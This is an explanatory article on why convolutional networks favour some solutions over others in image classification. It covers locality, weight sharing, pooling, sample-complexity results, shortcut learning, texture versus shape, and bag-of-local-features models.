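# Inductive biases of convolutional networks in image classification: why they favour some solutions over others

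## Convolutional networks and the idea of an inductive bias

A convolutional neural network is a program that sorts images into classes. It takes a photograph as a grid of numbers and uses millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, to compute a score for each class on a fixed list. A training procedure sets the weights without anyone specifying what a cat looks like. It adjusts them a few hundred photographs at a time until the scores agree with labels that people have supplied.

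Many rules would fit those labels equally well. One might depend on the animal's outline, another on its fur, and another on the sofa it sits on. Outline, fur and sofa are all cues, meaning properties of the image that carry information about its class. Researchers have spent most of a decade studying which cues a trained network relies on, and why.

### One image on its way through a network

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced a family of networks called ResNets. The 50-layer version, ResNet-50, later became a standard subject for experiments on texture and shape. Its input is a 224 × 224-pixel image with a red, green and blue value for each pixel, 150,528 numbers in all.

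The most obvious design would connect every unit in the first layer to every one of those numbers. *From Fully Connected Layers to Convolutions*, a chapter of an online textbook, calculates that even a modest layer of 1,000 units would need a billion weights for a one-megapixel greyscale photograph. The design also ignores which pixels are next to one another, although neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be alike and a whisker means the same thing wherever it appears.

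Convolution takes advantage of both facts. The network has a small grid of weights, a filter, which it lays over one patch of the image. It multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath, adds up the products, writes down the sum, and moves the filter along. For a greyscale image $X$ and a filter $K$ of $k \times k$ weights, the output at position $(i,j)$ is

$$Y(i,j)=\sum_{m=0}^{k-1}\sum_{n=0}^{k-1}K(m,n)\,X(i+m,\,j+n).$$

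Suppose the filter is 2 × 2, with −1 in its left column and 1 in its right, and the image is 3 × 3, with every row reading 0, 0, 9. The sum is 0 when the filter covers the first two columns, which are uniformly dark, and 18 when it covers the last two, where the image changes from dark to bright. The filter therefore detects vertical edges, and its grid of outputs, called the feature map, shows where they are. For a colour image, the filter has a layer of weights for each colour channel, and the sum includes all the layers.

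In a convolutional layer, each output depends only on a small patch of the input (local connectivity), and the same filter weights apply at every position (weight sharing). As a result, if a whisker moves ten pixels to the right, the response to it also moves ten places to the right in the feature map, as long as the filter moves one pixel at a time. This property is called translation equivariance. The two restrictions also greatly reduce the number of weights. The first layer of ResNet-50 has 64 filters, each covering 7 × 7 pixels in three colour channels, for a total of 9,408 weights. A fully connected layer with as many outputs would need about 121 billion.

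The filter's output then passes through a nonlinearity, usually the rectifier, which replaces negative sums with zero. Lin, Chen and Yan (2013), in *Network In Network*, write the two steps together as $f_{i,j,k}=\max(w_k^{T}x_{i,j},\,0)$, where $x_{i,j}$ is the patch at position $(i,j)$ and $w_k$ is the $k$-th filter. Without the nonlinearity, a stack of convolutions would be equivalent to one larger convolution, so depth would add no expressive power.

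Max pooling then shrinks the map by keeping only the largest value in each small window, so shifting a response by a pixel often leaves the output unchanged. ResNet-50 uses max pooling once, near the start, and afterwards shrinks its maps by moving some filters two pixels at a time (a stride of 2). The rest of the network is 16 blocks of three convolutions each, and each block adds its input back to its output.

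At the end, global average pooling replaces each feature map with its mean. Lin and colleagues, who proposed this step, noted that it "sums out the spatial information". The result is a list of 2,048 numbers, each of which measures how strongly some pattern is present on average, but not where it is. A last layer computes 1,000 weighted sums of these numbers, which are the class scores.

How large those patterns can be depends on the receptive field, the region of the input image that can affect a given unit. A unit in a first layer of 3 × 3 filters depends on 3 × 3 pixels. A unit one layer up draws on a 3 × 3 block of such units, whose patches overlap and together span 5 × 5 pixels. With filter sizes $k_l$ and strides $s_l$, the width after $L$ layers is

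$$r=1+\sum_{l=1}^{L}(k_l-1)\prod_{i<l}s_i ,$$

so three 3 × 3 layers with stride 1 give 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7 pixels. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, used this arithmetic to argue for small filters. Three such layers with $C$ channels (feature maps) each need $27C^2$ weights, while a single 7 × 7 layer needs $49C^2$ and has one rectifier instead of three.

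Strides make the receptive field grow much faster. The grid sizes and map counts in the table below are from He and colleagues. The receptive fields follow from the formula, assuming the first layer of a block shrinks the grid.

| Stage of ResNet-50 | Grid | Feature maps | Receptive field, pixels across |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution (7 × 7, stride 2) | 112 × 112 | 64 | 7 |
| Max pooling (3 × 3, stride 2) | 56 × 56 | 64 | 11 |
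| Blocks 1–3 | 56 × 56 | 256 | 35 |
| Blocks 4–7 | 28 × 28 | 512 | 99 |
| Blocks 8–13 | 14 × 14 | 1,024 | 291 |
| Blocks 14–16 | 7 × 7 | 2,048 | 483 |

In the last blocks, a unit's receptive field is wider than the image, so the unit could in principle respond to a whole cat. But *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) reports that the distribution of pixels' influence within the field approaches a bell curve, and that the region with real influence is only a fraction of the theoretical field.

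### How the weights get their values

Before training, the weights are random and so are the scores. The softmax function converts the scores $z_c$ into probabilities, $p_c=e^{z_c}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, and the cross-entropy loss measures how badly the network did on an image whose correct class is $y$:

$$L=-\log p_y .$$

Guessing uniformly among 1,000 classes assigns the correct class a probability of 0.001, which gives a loss of 6.9. The loss falls to 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 and to 0.01 at 0.99. For each weight, gradient descent computes whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, then moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it: $w \leftarrow w-\eta\,\partial L/\partial w$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. In practice, each step averages over a random batch of images, which is why the method is called stochastic gradient descent. He et al. used batches of 256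 images and up to 600,000 steps, or about 120 passes through their training set.

The loss depends only on the probability, so a network that reaches 0.99 from the fur has the same loss on that image as one that reaches it from the outline.

The images usually come from the part of ImageNet used for an annual contest. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers queried image search engines for each class in several languages, then paid online workers to vote on whether each picture contained the object. The resulting dataset has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes, with another 50,000 images for validation and 100,000 for testing. The labels are good, with only five errors found in a manual check of 1,500 test images.

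Two features of the collection matter for which cues a network uses. First, the classes include 120 breeds of dog, some very hard to tell apart. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this with pictures of a Siberian husky and an Eskimo dog. Second, in the average class the object fills only 35.8 per cent of the picture, which leaves plenty of background to learn from. Researchers report accuracy as top-1, where the highest-scoring class must be correct, or top-5, where the correct class must be among the five highest-scoring.

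Networks rarely train on the whole photograph. Random-crop augmentation cuts out a different piece each time an image is used. He and colleagues rescaled each picture so that its shorter side measured between 256 and 480 pixels, then cut out a random 224 × 224 square, which for a square photograph is between 22 and 77 per cent of the area. Szegedy and colleagues recommend a more drastic method, in which the patch covers 8 to 100 per cent of the image area and has an aspect ratio between 3/4 and 4/3. The crop keeps the label of the full picture, so a patch of a cat's flank with no head, legs or outline is still labelled "cat". This is a reason to suspect that cropping itself favours some cues over others, and experimenters have since tested this.

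### Two rules that fit, and a hairless cat

If every cat in a training set of cats and frogs is furry, a classifier could learn to recognise cats by their fur or by their form. Both rules label every training picture correctly, and both will pass a test on new pictures from the same source. They disagree on a Sphynx, a cat breed with no visible coat, which the fur rule labels a frog and the form rule labels a cat.

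Both rules fit the training pictures, so the pictures cannot settle which one is right. If training still produces the fur rule time after time, the cause must be something other than the fit. That cause is the system's inductive bias, which is whatever makes it prefer one solution over others that fit the training data equally well. "Bias" is not a criticism here, because a system without any would have no basis for an answer about the Sphynx.

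The introductory site AISafety.info gives an even simpler example. Someone occasionally records their energy level over a few days, joins the points with straight lines, and extends the outermost lines forever. This works well enough between the points, but beyond them the predicted energy level keeps rising or falling without limit, which no one's energy does. More data of the same kind would not help, because the fault is in the decision to use straight lines.

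Real networks behave like this too. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small, fully connected network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these images, based on shape, location or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. People go by shape, but the network had learned location, and it did no better than guessing when the test images broke that pattern. Geirhos and colleagues call such a rule a shortcut because it works on the training distribution but fails when conditions change. They add in a footnote that a convolutional network could not have taken this particular shortcut, "by design", though elsewhere in the paper they say only that convolutions make location harder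 to use. Either way, changing the architecture changes which rule the network learns from the same images and labels.

A convolutional network's preference for some solutions over others might come from four sources: its architecture, learning rule, training data and training procedure. The architecture includes the size of the filters, weight sharing, pooling and depth. The learning rule, meaning the loss together with gradient descent, may reach some solutions sooner than others. The training data may contain one cue in cleaner or more plentiful form. The training procedure, with its crops, flips, colour changes and number of passes, determines what the network receives. Geirhos and colleagues divide these sources slightly differently, listing the loss and the optimisation separately and treating changes to the images as part of the data.

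The training data fit less clearly on this list than the other items do. If fur predicts "cat" better than outline does in the training set, the two rules no longer fit the data equally well, and no inductive bias is needed to explain a preference for fur. An experimenter has to rule this out before attributing the preference to the architecture or gradient descent.

The sources of bias also interact. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) describes a test on collages that paired an MNIST handwritten digit with a small CIFAR photograph, where either half was enough to predict the label. A network with ordinary ReLU activations was prone to shortcut learning, and a different nonlinearity could steer learning towards one half or the other. The paper concludes that the well-known bias towards simple solutions depends on how the architecture and the data align, and is not an inevitable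 effect of gradient descent.

### Texture, local shape, global shape

In the cat example, the fur is the texture and the cat's form is the shape. In technical usage, texture usually means a pattern whose statistics are the same across an image region, so one patch of fur or brickwork looks much like the next. Local shape means contours and parts visible within a small patch, such as an ear or an eye. Global shape is the object's overall form, including how its parts are arranged, with the ears on top of the head and the head at one end of the body.

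The border between shape and texture is blurry. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018), whose experiments started much of the present debate, gives the example of a bottle, which has a shape, although a picture packed with bottles counts as a texture. The neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte goes further in Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures*, describing texture as "shape at a fine scale".

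Studies also define shape differently. Geirhos and colleagues define "object shape" as the set of contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form. This definition covers more than the silhouette and does not separate local from global shape, so it includes the contour of an eye. A study that scrambles the arrangement of parts but leaves every eye intact measures something different, even if both are called shape.

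### The shape hypothesis and the texture hypothesis

For some years the standard account was that networks recognise objects by combining simpler parts. In this account, early layers detect edges, later ones combine the edges into wheels and windows, and the last ones combine these into cars. Geirhos and colleagues call this the shape hypothesis and quote Kriegeskorte, who wrote in 2015 that a network acquires "complex knowledge about the kinds of shapes associated with each category".

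Two findings supported the view that convolutional networks classify objects by global shape, but neither established it. Visualisations of what excites units in the upper layers often showed object parts. A unit that responds to wheels is evidence that the network uses wheels, but not that their position matters. One group also found that networks put shape before colour when they classify objects, but this did not establish whether they put shape before texture.

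The rival texture hypothesis holds that textures matter more than global shape for these networks. Geirhos and colleagues gathered earlier hints in its favour. Networks could still classify images whose textures survived but whose global structure had been destroyed, and they did badly on sketches, which keep the shape but drop the texture. The sketch results are weaker evidence, since a network trained only on photographs may fail on line drawings just because they are unfamiliar. Geirhos and colleagues raised this problem themselves and then tested networks on images whose shape and texture conflict. They found a strong bias towards texture, but the interpretation of this result is now disputed.

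Kriegeskorte told Quanta Magazine that the result was changing how researchers understand these networks. He was surprised that training on standard images does not automatically make a network combine local features into global shape, even though its architecture allows it to.

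## What locality, weight sharing and pooling make easy to learn

An architecture can allow a solution without making it easy to find. For example, a wide enough fully connected network can reproduce any convolutional network exactly, since training could in principle set the surplus weights to zero and give the others matching values. The advantage of convolution on images must therefore lie in what training finds and how many examples that takes, not in what the network can compute.

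Sample complexity is the number of training examples a learner needs before its error on new examples drops below a chosen level. A rule is easy for an architecture to learn if this number is small.

### A task that is hard for fully connected networks

Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, constructed a task with a provable gap between the two architectures. Each input is a list of $2d$ random numbers drawn independently from a bell curve, and the label records which half of the list has the larger sum of squares:

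$$y=\operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{d}x_i^2-\sum_{i=d+1}^{2d}x_i^2\Big).$$

Their argument against fully connected networks is about symmetry. Each input is a point in a space of $2d$ dimensions, and a fully connected network trained by stochastic gradient descent does just as well if all the points, training and test alike, are rotated in the same way. For a photograph, such a rotation would mix all the pixel values together and leave something that looks like noise, rather than turn the picture on its side.

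Linear regression shows why. If the columns of $X$ are the inputs and $y$ holds the targets, each step of gradient descent is

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta X(X^{T}w_t-y).$$

If we replace $X$ with $UX$, where $U$ is a rotation, and start from $Uw_0$ instead of $w_0$, the two rotations inside the bracket cancel. Every later $w_t$ then becomes $Uw_t$, and the prediction for a rotated test point, $(Uw_t)^{T}(Ux)$, equals the original prediction, $w_t^{T}x$. Random starting weights drawn from a Gaussian are equally likely to point in any direction, so starting from $Uw_0$ doesn't change the distribution of outcomes. In a deep network, the same reasoning applies to each neuron in the first layer.

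This symmetry increases the number of training examples a learner needs. The learner must do equally well on every rotated version of the task, so the training labels have to identify the right version. Li and colleagues show that there are at least $(C/\varepsilon)^{d(d-1)/2}$ clearly different versions, where $\varepsilon$ is how often two versions must disagree to count as different and $C$ is a constant. Each label supplies at most one bit of information, so choosing among $N$ versions takes about $\log_2 N$ labels. Here that logarithm grows with $d^2$, so the learner needs $\Omega(d^2)$ examples, meaning at least some constant times $d^2$.

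A two-layer convolutional network needs only $O(1)$ examples, a number that does not grow with $d$. It can square the inputs, add up the squares within each half and compare the totals, which leaves very few weights to learn. The task suits the network especially well, because the designer can make the pooling regions coincide with the two halves.

The gap also appears in experiments. Li and colleagues labelled images by whether the first colour channel had more energy than the second. They used both random noise and CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 × 32-pixel photographs. Convolutional networks with 10 channels per hidden layer consistently beat fully connected networks with thousands of units per layer.

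The $d^2$ bound does not cover Adam, a popular optimiser that scales the step for each weight separately and so breaks the rotation symmetry. Adam keeps a weaker symmetry, in which shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way leaves the predictions of a fully connected network unchanged. Li and colleagues illustrate this case with a row of $d$ pixels, all black except two white ones that are either adjacent or separated by one black pixel. When there are few training examples, some shuffle will often leave all of them unchanged while turning a new adjacent pair into a separated pair. The learner must then give both pairs the same answer, so it gets one of them wrong.

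In a task that Li and colleagues present as a miniature texture problem, a fully connected network needs at least $d/10$ training examples to bring its expected error down to a quarter, where $d$ is the number of pixels. For a row of 1,000 pixels, that is at least 100 examples. With only five examples, a convolutional network that fits them all has a 7 in 8 chance of making no errors.

### Locality without weight sharing

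Both proofs compare a network that has locality and weight sharing with one that has neither. To separate the effects of locality and weight sharing, theorists use a locally connected network, in which each unit still receives only a small patch but every position has its own filter.

Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024), in *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*, compared all three architectures on a task where the signal sits in one of $k$ patches of $d$ pixels. They proved that $O(k+d)$ examples are enough for a convolutional network, while a locally connected one needs at least on the order of $kd$ and at most $k(k+d)$, and a fully connected one at least $k^2d$. Locality and weight sharing therefore each reduce the number of examples needed. For 16 patches of 100 pixels, the formulas give 116 for the convolutional network, 1,600 to 1,856 for the locally connected one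 and 25,600 for the fully connected one. The bounds leave out constant factors, so these figures indicate only rough proportions.

Mori and Weber (2026), in *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, tracked training exactly in a simpler model, where a "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs of a fixed "teacher" network with one small filter. The input has $P$ positions with $D$ numbers at each. If the positions are statistically independent, the convolutional student follows the same learning curve as the locally connected one, but exactly $P$ times faster, because each step corrects the shared filter using all $P$ positions, while each separate filter is corrected using only its own.

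Locality has a smaller effect in this model. The number of examples the student needs is proportional to $D$ if its filter is the same size as the teacher's, and to $D\log D$ if its filter is larger. The teacher's filter fits at several positions inside a larger one, and early in training the student partly matches several of these positions at once. Its error then plateaus until small random differences in the starting weights have grown enough to favour one position.

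Positions in natural images are correlated, which gives weight sharing a drawback. If the labels are noisy, training never fully converges, and some error remains. The convolutional student applies the same faulty filter at every position, so its mistakes add up on correlated inputs, whereas the mistakes of the locally connected student's separate filters partly cancel. With six positions and a correlation of 0.5 between them, Mori and Weber's formulas put the convolutional student's remaining error at about 3.2 times the locally connected student's, at the same small learning rate. When they tuned the learning rate for each student, the locally connected one did better only in short training runs, and the convolutional one did better in long runs.

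Weight sharing also rules out some solutions. The convolutional student sums its filter's outputs over all positions, so its answer stays the same when the whole input shifts (if whatever leaves one end returns at the other). It therefore cannot learn to label an object by its location, which is what the small fully connected network learned to do with the stars and moons. The locally connected student could learn such a rule.

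### Shuffling the pixels

A fixed shuffle of the pixels is one of the rotations in Li and colleagues' argument, so it should make no difference to a fully connected network. It should hurt a convolutional network, because its filters rely on neighbouring pixels being related.

*Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data* (2019) tests this by shuffling the pixels of the MNIST handwritten digits in the same way for every training and test image. The convolutional network reached 99.5 per cent accuracy on the normal digits but learned more slowly and less well on the shuffled ones. A fully connected network, made up of only the convolutional network's last layers, performed almost identically on both. On the shuffled digits, it did better than the convolutional network throughout training. Convolutional layers can therefore harm performance when the assumption of locality is wrong for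 the data.

Deza, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchically Compositional Tasks and Deep Convolutional Networks*, extended the test to three tasks. They started from a mathematical result about functions built up from local pieces, such as

$$f(a,b,c,d)=h\big(g_1(a,b),\,g_2(c,d)\big).$$

Some functions are built up in levels, with each step combining only a few inputs. A deep network with the same layout can approximate such a function with a number of weights that grows in proportion to the number of inputs, whereas in a shallow network the number can grow exponentially. This reduction comes from locality at every level, and weight sharing adds comparatively little. Recognising an object from its parts, and the parts from their edges, seems to work this way. But the result covers only what a network can represent. It does not establish which real tasks have this structure or whether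 training finds it.

Deza and colleagues therefore shuffled CIFAR-10 images to different degrees. One method rearranged blocks without changing their contents, starting with large blocks and moving to smaller and smaller ones. The other kept the coarse layout and scrambled the pixels within it. They used the same shuffle in training and testing, so no information was lost. They compared VGG11, an 11-layer convolutional network, with several fully connected networks, two of which had as many weights as VGG11, and trained every network five times.

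In object recognition, VGG11 clearly outperformed fully connected networks of the same size on normal images. Shuffling did not affect the fully connected networks, but VGG11's lead shrank as the shuffling increased and disappeared when the images were fully shuffled. A tiny convolutional network with about 6,000 weights roughly matched the fully connected networks on normal images, so the number of weights does not explain the result. The pattern was the same when Deza and colleagues replaced the textures in the photographs with those of paintings, so locality helps with more than the objects' natural textures.

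In the colour task, the networks estimated the average colour of the image. This is a single weighted sum in which every pixel counts equally, so shuffling does not change it. A shallow fully connected network can compute it exactly and had a lower error than VGG11, but the convolutional network caught up as the shuffling increased.

The texture result is harder to interpret. Deza and colleagues turned each photograph into a texture with no recognisable object and trained the networks to predict the original class. The convolutional networks did slightly better than the fully connected ones, and shuffling the pixels hardly affected any of them. Deza and colleagues attribute this to the simpler structure of texture, which requires one layer of local measurements and a summary, but no hierarchy of parts. But those local measurements depend on which pixels are neighbours, and a full shuffle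 destroys that too. Colour may be a better explanation. The textures began as noise with the colours of the original photograph, and shuffling doesn't change an image's colours. A network could have used blue for ships and green for frogs in every condition. A greyscale version of the task would test this.

Deza and colleagues ran a preliminary test of whether a fully connected network could discover locality with enough training. They gave the network the weights of a convolutional one and added a small number of long-range connections, which raised the number of non-zero weights in the first layer from 72,900 to 77,005. The combined size of the added weights kept growing during training, so gradient descent did not return the network to a convolution even though it started close to one.

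### How small patches limit memorising

The results so far concern how many examples a network needs. Liang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?*, study which solutions gradient descent can settle on and how locality changes that set.

For a loss with a single weight, $L=\lambda w^2/2$, the constant $\lambda$ measures how sharply the loss curves. A gradient step of size $\eta$ changes $w$ to $(1-\eta\lambda)w$. If $\lambda$ is larger than $2/\eta$, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. With many weights, $\lambda$ becomes the largest curvature in any direction, called the sharpness. In practice, a network's sharpness tends to rise during training until it stays near $2/\eta$, which researchers call the edge of stability. A finite step size therefore excludes very sharp solutions, even if they fit the training data perfectly.

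Liang and colleagues worked out what this exclusion means for a two-layer network in which each filter sees only small patches. For every solution below the threshold,

$$\sum_k |v_k|\,\|w_k\|\,g_k\;\le\;\frac{1}{\eta}-\frac12+(R+1)\sqrt{2L}.$$

Here $w_k$ holds the weights of filter $k$, $v_k$ is the weight on its output, $L$ is the training loss and $R$ limits the size of the inputs. The factor $g_k$ depends on how many training patches activate the filter and how strongly. A filter that responds to many patches has a large $g_k$, so its weights must stay small, while a filter that responds to only one patch has a $g_k$ close to zero and can have very large weights.

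A network could memorise its training images without becoming sharp by devoting one filter to each image and storing its label there, right or wrong. This is easy in a fully connected network, where the "patch" is the whole image, because a single unit can separate one point on a high-dimensional sphere from the others with a flat cut. Small patches of the same images crowd together near the centre of a low-dimensional space, so a filter that responds to one patch will usually respond to many.

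For inputs of this kind, Liang and colleagues prove that the gap between training error and test error shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/6}$ with $n$ training examples, provided the patches are much smaller than the image. This rate is slow, since halving the bound takes 64 times as much data. A fully connected network has no useful guarantee of this sort.

The protection depends on the data. If every training image contains a patch of maximal length that appears nowhere else, a local network can fit any labels and stay below the threshold. Liang and colleagues confirmed this with random patches.

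Photographs appear to have the kind of patches that help convolutional networks avoid fitting noise. In a sample of ten million 3 × 3 colour patches from CIFAR-10, three directions accounted for 90 per cent of the variation among the 27 numbers in a patch. Whole images, with 3,072 numbers each, needed more than 100 directions to reach the same share. Liang and colleagues trained a fully connected network and a convolutional one on CIFAR-10 with noisy labels. The fully connected network fitted the noise and the convolutional one largely did not, although both stayed near the same sharpness.

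This effect comes from locality. The main model also has weight sharing and global average pooling, but Liang and colleagues call both non-essential and prove a similar result without weight sharing. In that version, the constraint on each filter depends on the patches at its own location rather than the patches from all locations together.

### Patterns that pooling hides

Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) found in *Neural Anisotropy Directions* that a network that can recognise photographs may still have trouble with a task simple enough for a single weighted sum, depending on which weighted sum the task requires.

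They built images of 32 × 32 pixels according to

$$x=\varepsilon y v+w,$$

where $y$ is the class, either 1 or −1, $v$ is a fixed pattern and $w$ is random noise that never overlaps with $v$. The two classes differ only in whether the pattern is added or subtracted. Multiplying each pixel by the matching value in $v$ and adding up the products gives the right answer every time. For $v$, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used wave patterns of different widths and orientations, and trained a fresh network on 10,000 images for each.

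The networks included ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, which both classify photographs well. They reached nearly 100 per cent accuracy on the training images for every pattern, but did well on new images for only some patterns. For the others, they had memorised the noise, and logistic regression, just a weighted sum followed by a threshold, did better.

Pooling is a large part of why convolutional networks learn slowly varying patterns more easily than rapidly varying ones. Suppose a layer averages each pair of neighbouring pixels and keeps one number per pair. The pattern 1, −1, 1, −1 becomes 0, 0, and no later layer can recover it. The pattern 1, 1, −1, −1 becomes 1, −1 and survives. Averaging weakens patterns that alternate at rates between these two. Keeping only half the positions also makes some different patterns look the same, so they interfere with each other.

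Pooling also affects how fast a network learns, even when it preserves the useful information. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues analysed a simplified linear network and found that if pooling weakens the useful pattern more than the noise, the noise causes the loss to curve sharply in irrelevant directions. Gradient descent then oscillates along those directions and makes slow progress in the useful one.

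Removing the pooling layers from the real networks made accuracy much more even across patterns and improved it overall. It also gives a network more capacity to memorise, so excess capacity cannot explain the original failures.

### What is there before training

Training a network on every possible pattern would take too long, so Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used untrained networks to estimate which patterns an architecture favours. They drew random weights many times, measured how the output would respond to a small change in each pixel, and calculated the directions (patterns across all the pixels, like $v$ above) in which these responses were strongest. They call the resulting patterns, ranked from most to least favoured, the architecture's neural anisotropy directions.

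Each architecture has its own ranking, which predicts how well it learns in training. On the two-class task, accuracy fell steadily as $v$ moved down the list. The ranking is separate from any general frequency bias of the kind theorists have studied in linear convolutional networks, because it does not simply run from coarse patterns to fine ones.

Two experiments on CIFAR-10 extend this to photographs. In the first, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues hid a faint pattern in each training image that gave away its class, trained a ResNet-18 on these images and tested it on normal ones. The network could fit the training set using either the pattern or the objects. If the pattern was near the top of the untrained architecture's ranking, the network made little use of the objects, so test accuracy was very low. If it was near the bottom, the network learned the objects almost as if the pattern were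 not there. This is a direct example of inductive bias, since the ranking indicates before training which of two predictive cues the network will use.

For the second experiment they reversed the list, rewriting every image so that its content along the most preferred direction now lay along the least preferred, and so on. This is another rotation, so it loses no information. The networks still fitted the training images almost perfectly, but their accuracy on new images dropped considerably. By Li and colleagues' argument, a fully connected network trained by ordinary gradient descent would not have been affected. Standard convolutional architectures suit photographs partly because their preferred directions contain the useful information, either by chance or because years of trial and error have selected architectures for which this is true.

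Untrained networks have also done surprisingly well in comparisons with the brain. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compares networks with human brain scans by checking whether pairs of images that produce similar responses in one also do so in the other. In V1, the first area of the cortex to process visual input, an untrained convolutional network matched the brain better than a trained one, although it classified only 10 per cent of images correctly and the trained network classified 75 per cent correctly.

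The untrained network's correlation with V1 was only 0.053, so neither network models V1 well. The advantage remained in all five repetitions after controlling for differences in how the networks normalise their responses. In the inferior temporal cortex, a later area involved in recognising objects, the comparison found no clear difference between the networks. The finding fits the view that local filters, rectifiers and pooling produce something like early vision without any learning, but it is not evidence that they produce object recognition.

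### From the theorems to a photograph classifier

The settings of these studies differ a great deal from a network like ResNet-50.

| | Inputs | Network | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, main proof | Independent random numbers | Two layers, one filter | Best fit to the examples |
| Mori and Weber | Random numbers, equally correlated between all positions | One filter, outputs summed | Each example used once, squared error |
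| Liang and colleagues, main bound | Points spread evenly over a sphere | Two layers | Full-batch gradient descent, squared error |
| Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, two-class task | One pattern plus noise | Standard deep networks | To nearly 100% training accuracy |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Cropped photographs | 50 layers | Batches of 256, cross-entropy, about 120 passes |

Depth is probably the most serious difference. The CIFAR-10 patches that Liang and colleagues measured have 27 numbers each and don't change during training. In the last blocks of ResNet-50, a 3 × 3 filter takes in 4,608 numbers from 512 feature maps, and these numbers change as the earlier layers learn. Liang and colleagues leave this case to future work. Depth also weakens locality, since the receptive fields in the last blocks are wider than the photograph.

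The proofs also leave open whether a convolutional network will recognise the cat by its fur or its outline. They explain why it needs fewer photographs than a fully connected network, but it can use either cue, and no theorem here ranks them. Li and colleagues' two-pixel task suggests that local texture is extremely easy to learn. The mathematics behind the shuffling study shows that a hierarchy of parts is easy to represent, which favours shape, but does not establish that gradient descent will find one. The hidden-pattern experiment is the only one of these studies in which two cues competed on the same photographs. The architecture did influence which cue the network used, but one of the cues was an artificial pattern that no camera would produce.

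## Local patches and the global arrangement of parts

A classifier could identify a cat from the arrangement of its parts, or just from the presence of ears, legs and fur anywhere in the picture. The most successful image classifiers before deep learning, called bag-of-features models, ignored the arrangement. They matched small pieces of the image to a vocabulary of "visual words" and classified the image by how often each word occurred. They reached up to 75 per cent top-5 accuracy on ImageNet. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a convolutional network with the same limitation to test how well it could perform.

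### Adding up evidence from patches

Brendel and Bethge's network, BagNet, is a ResNet-50 with most of its 3 × 3 filters replaced by 1 × 1 filters. A 1 × 1 filter combines the feature maps at a single position, so it doesn't widen the receptive field. They made three versions, with receptive fields 9, 17 and 33 pixels across in the last convolutional layer. Even a 33-pixel patch covers about 2 per cent of a 224 × 224-pixel image.

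BagNet computes 2,048 features for each patch. A weighted sum of these features then gives the evidence for each class in that patch, regardless of what the other patches contain. The network averages this evidence over all the patches, and the softmax function turns the averages into probabilities. For $N$ patches $x_1,\dots,x_N$, the score of class $c$ is

$$z_c=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N}w_c^{T}f(x_p),$$

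where $f(x_p)$ is the list of features for patch $p$ and $w_c$ holds the weights for the class. The formula contains no term for where a patch is.

Suppose an image has only four patches and there are two classes:

| Patch | Evidence for "cat" | Evidence for "frog" |
|---|---|---|
| Pointed ear | 4 | 0 |
| Fur | 3 | 1 |
| Round eye | 1 | 3 |
| Grass | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 2 | 1.5 |

The softmax gives "cat" a probability of 0.62. If we move the ear to the bottom of the picture and the grass to the top, the rows of the table change order but the averages stay at 2 and 1.5, so the probability stays at 0.62. The arrangement would matter only if the score had a term that depended on two patches together, such as a bonus for "cat" when the ear is above the eye.

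BagNet's patches overlap, so cutting up a photograph and shuffling the pieces creates new patches across the cuts, which can change the score. The arrangement within a patch also matters, so a BagNet with 33-by-33-pixel patches can learn that a pupil belongs in the middle of an eye.

An ordinary ResNet-50 also averages over positions at the end, but its last units can take input from the whole image, so one of them could respond to an ear above an eye before the averaging.

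### How far small patches go on ImageNet

Geirhos and colleagues trained BagNets and a ResNet-50 separately on ImageNet and on Stylized-ImageNet, which replaces each picture's texture with the style of a randomly chosen painting. They measured each network's top-5 accuracy on validation images from the dataset it was trained on.

| Network | ImageNet | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 70.0% | 10.0% |
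| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% |

On ImageNet, where random guessing would score 0.5 per cent, the 33-pixel BagNet comes within 6.5 percentage points of the ResNet-50 without using any relationship between distant parts. Local evidence is therefore enough for most of ImageNet. This is a result about the dataset and does not establish that an ordinary network uses only local evidence. A ResNet-50 could reach the same answers from the arrangement of parts, or from both kinds of evidence.

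On Stylized-ImageNet the gap grows to 30.1 points, so a ResNet-50 can learn to use regions larger than 33 pixels when small patches are not enough, though these regions could still be much smaller than the object. The restyling leaves some useful local information, since the 33-pixel BagNet still classifies almost half the images correctly.

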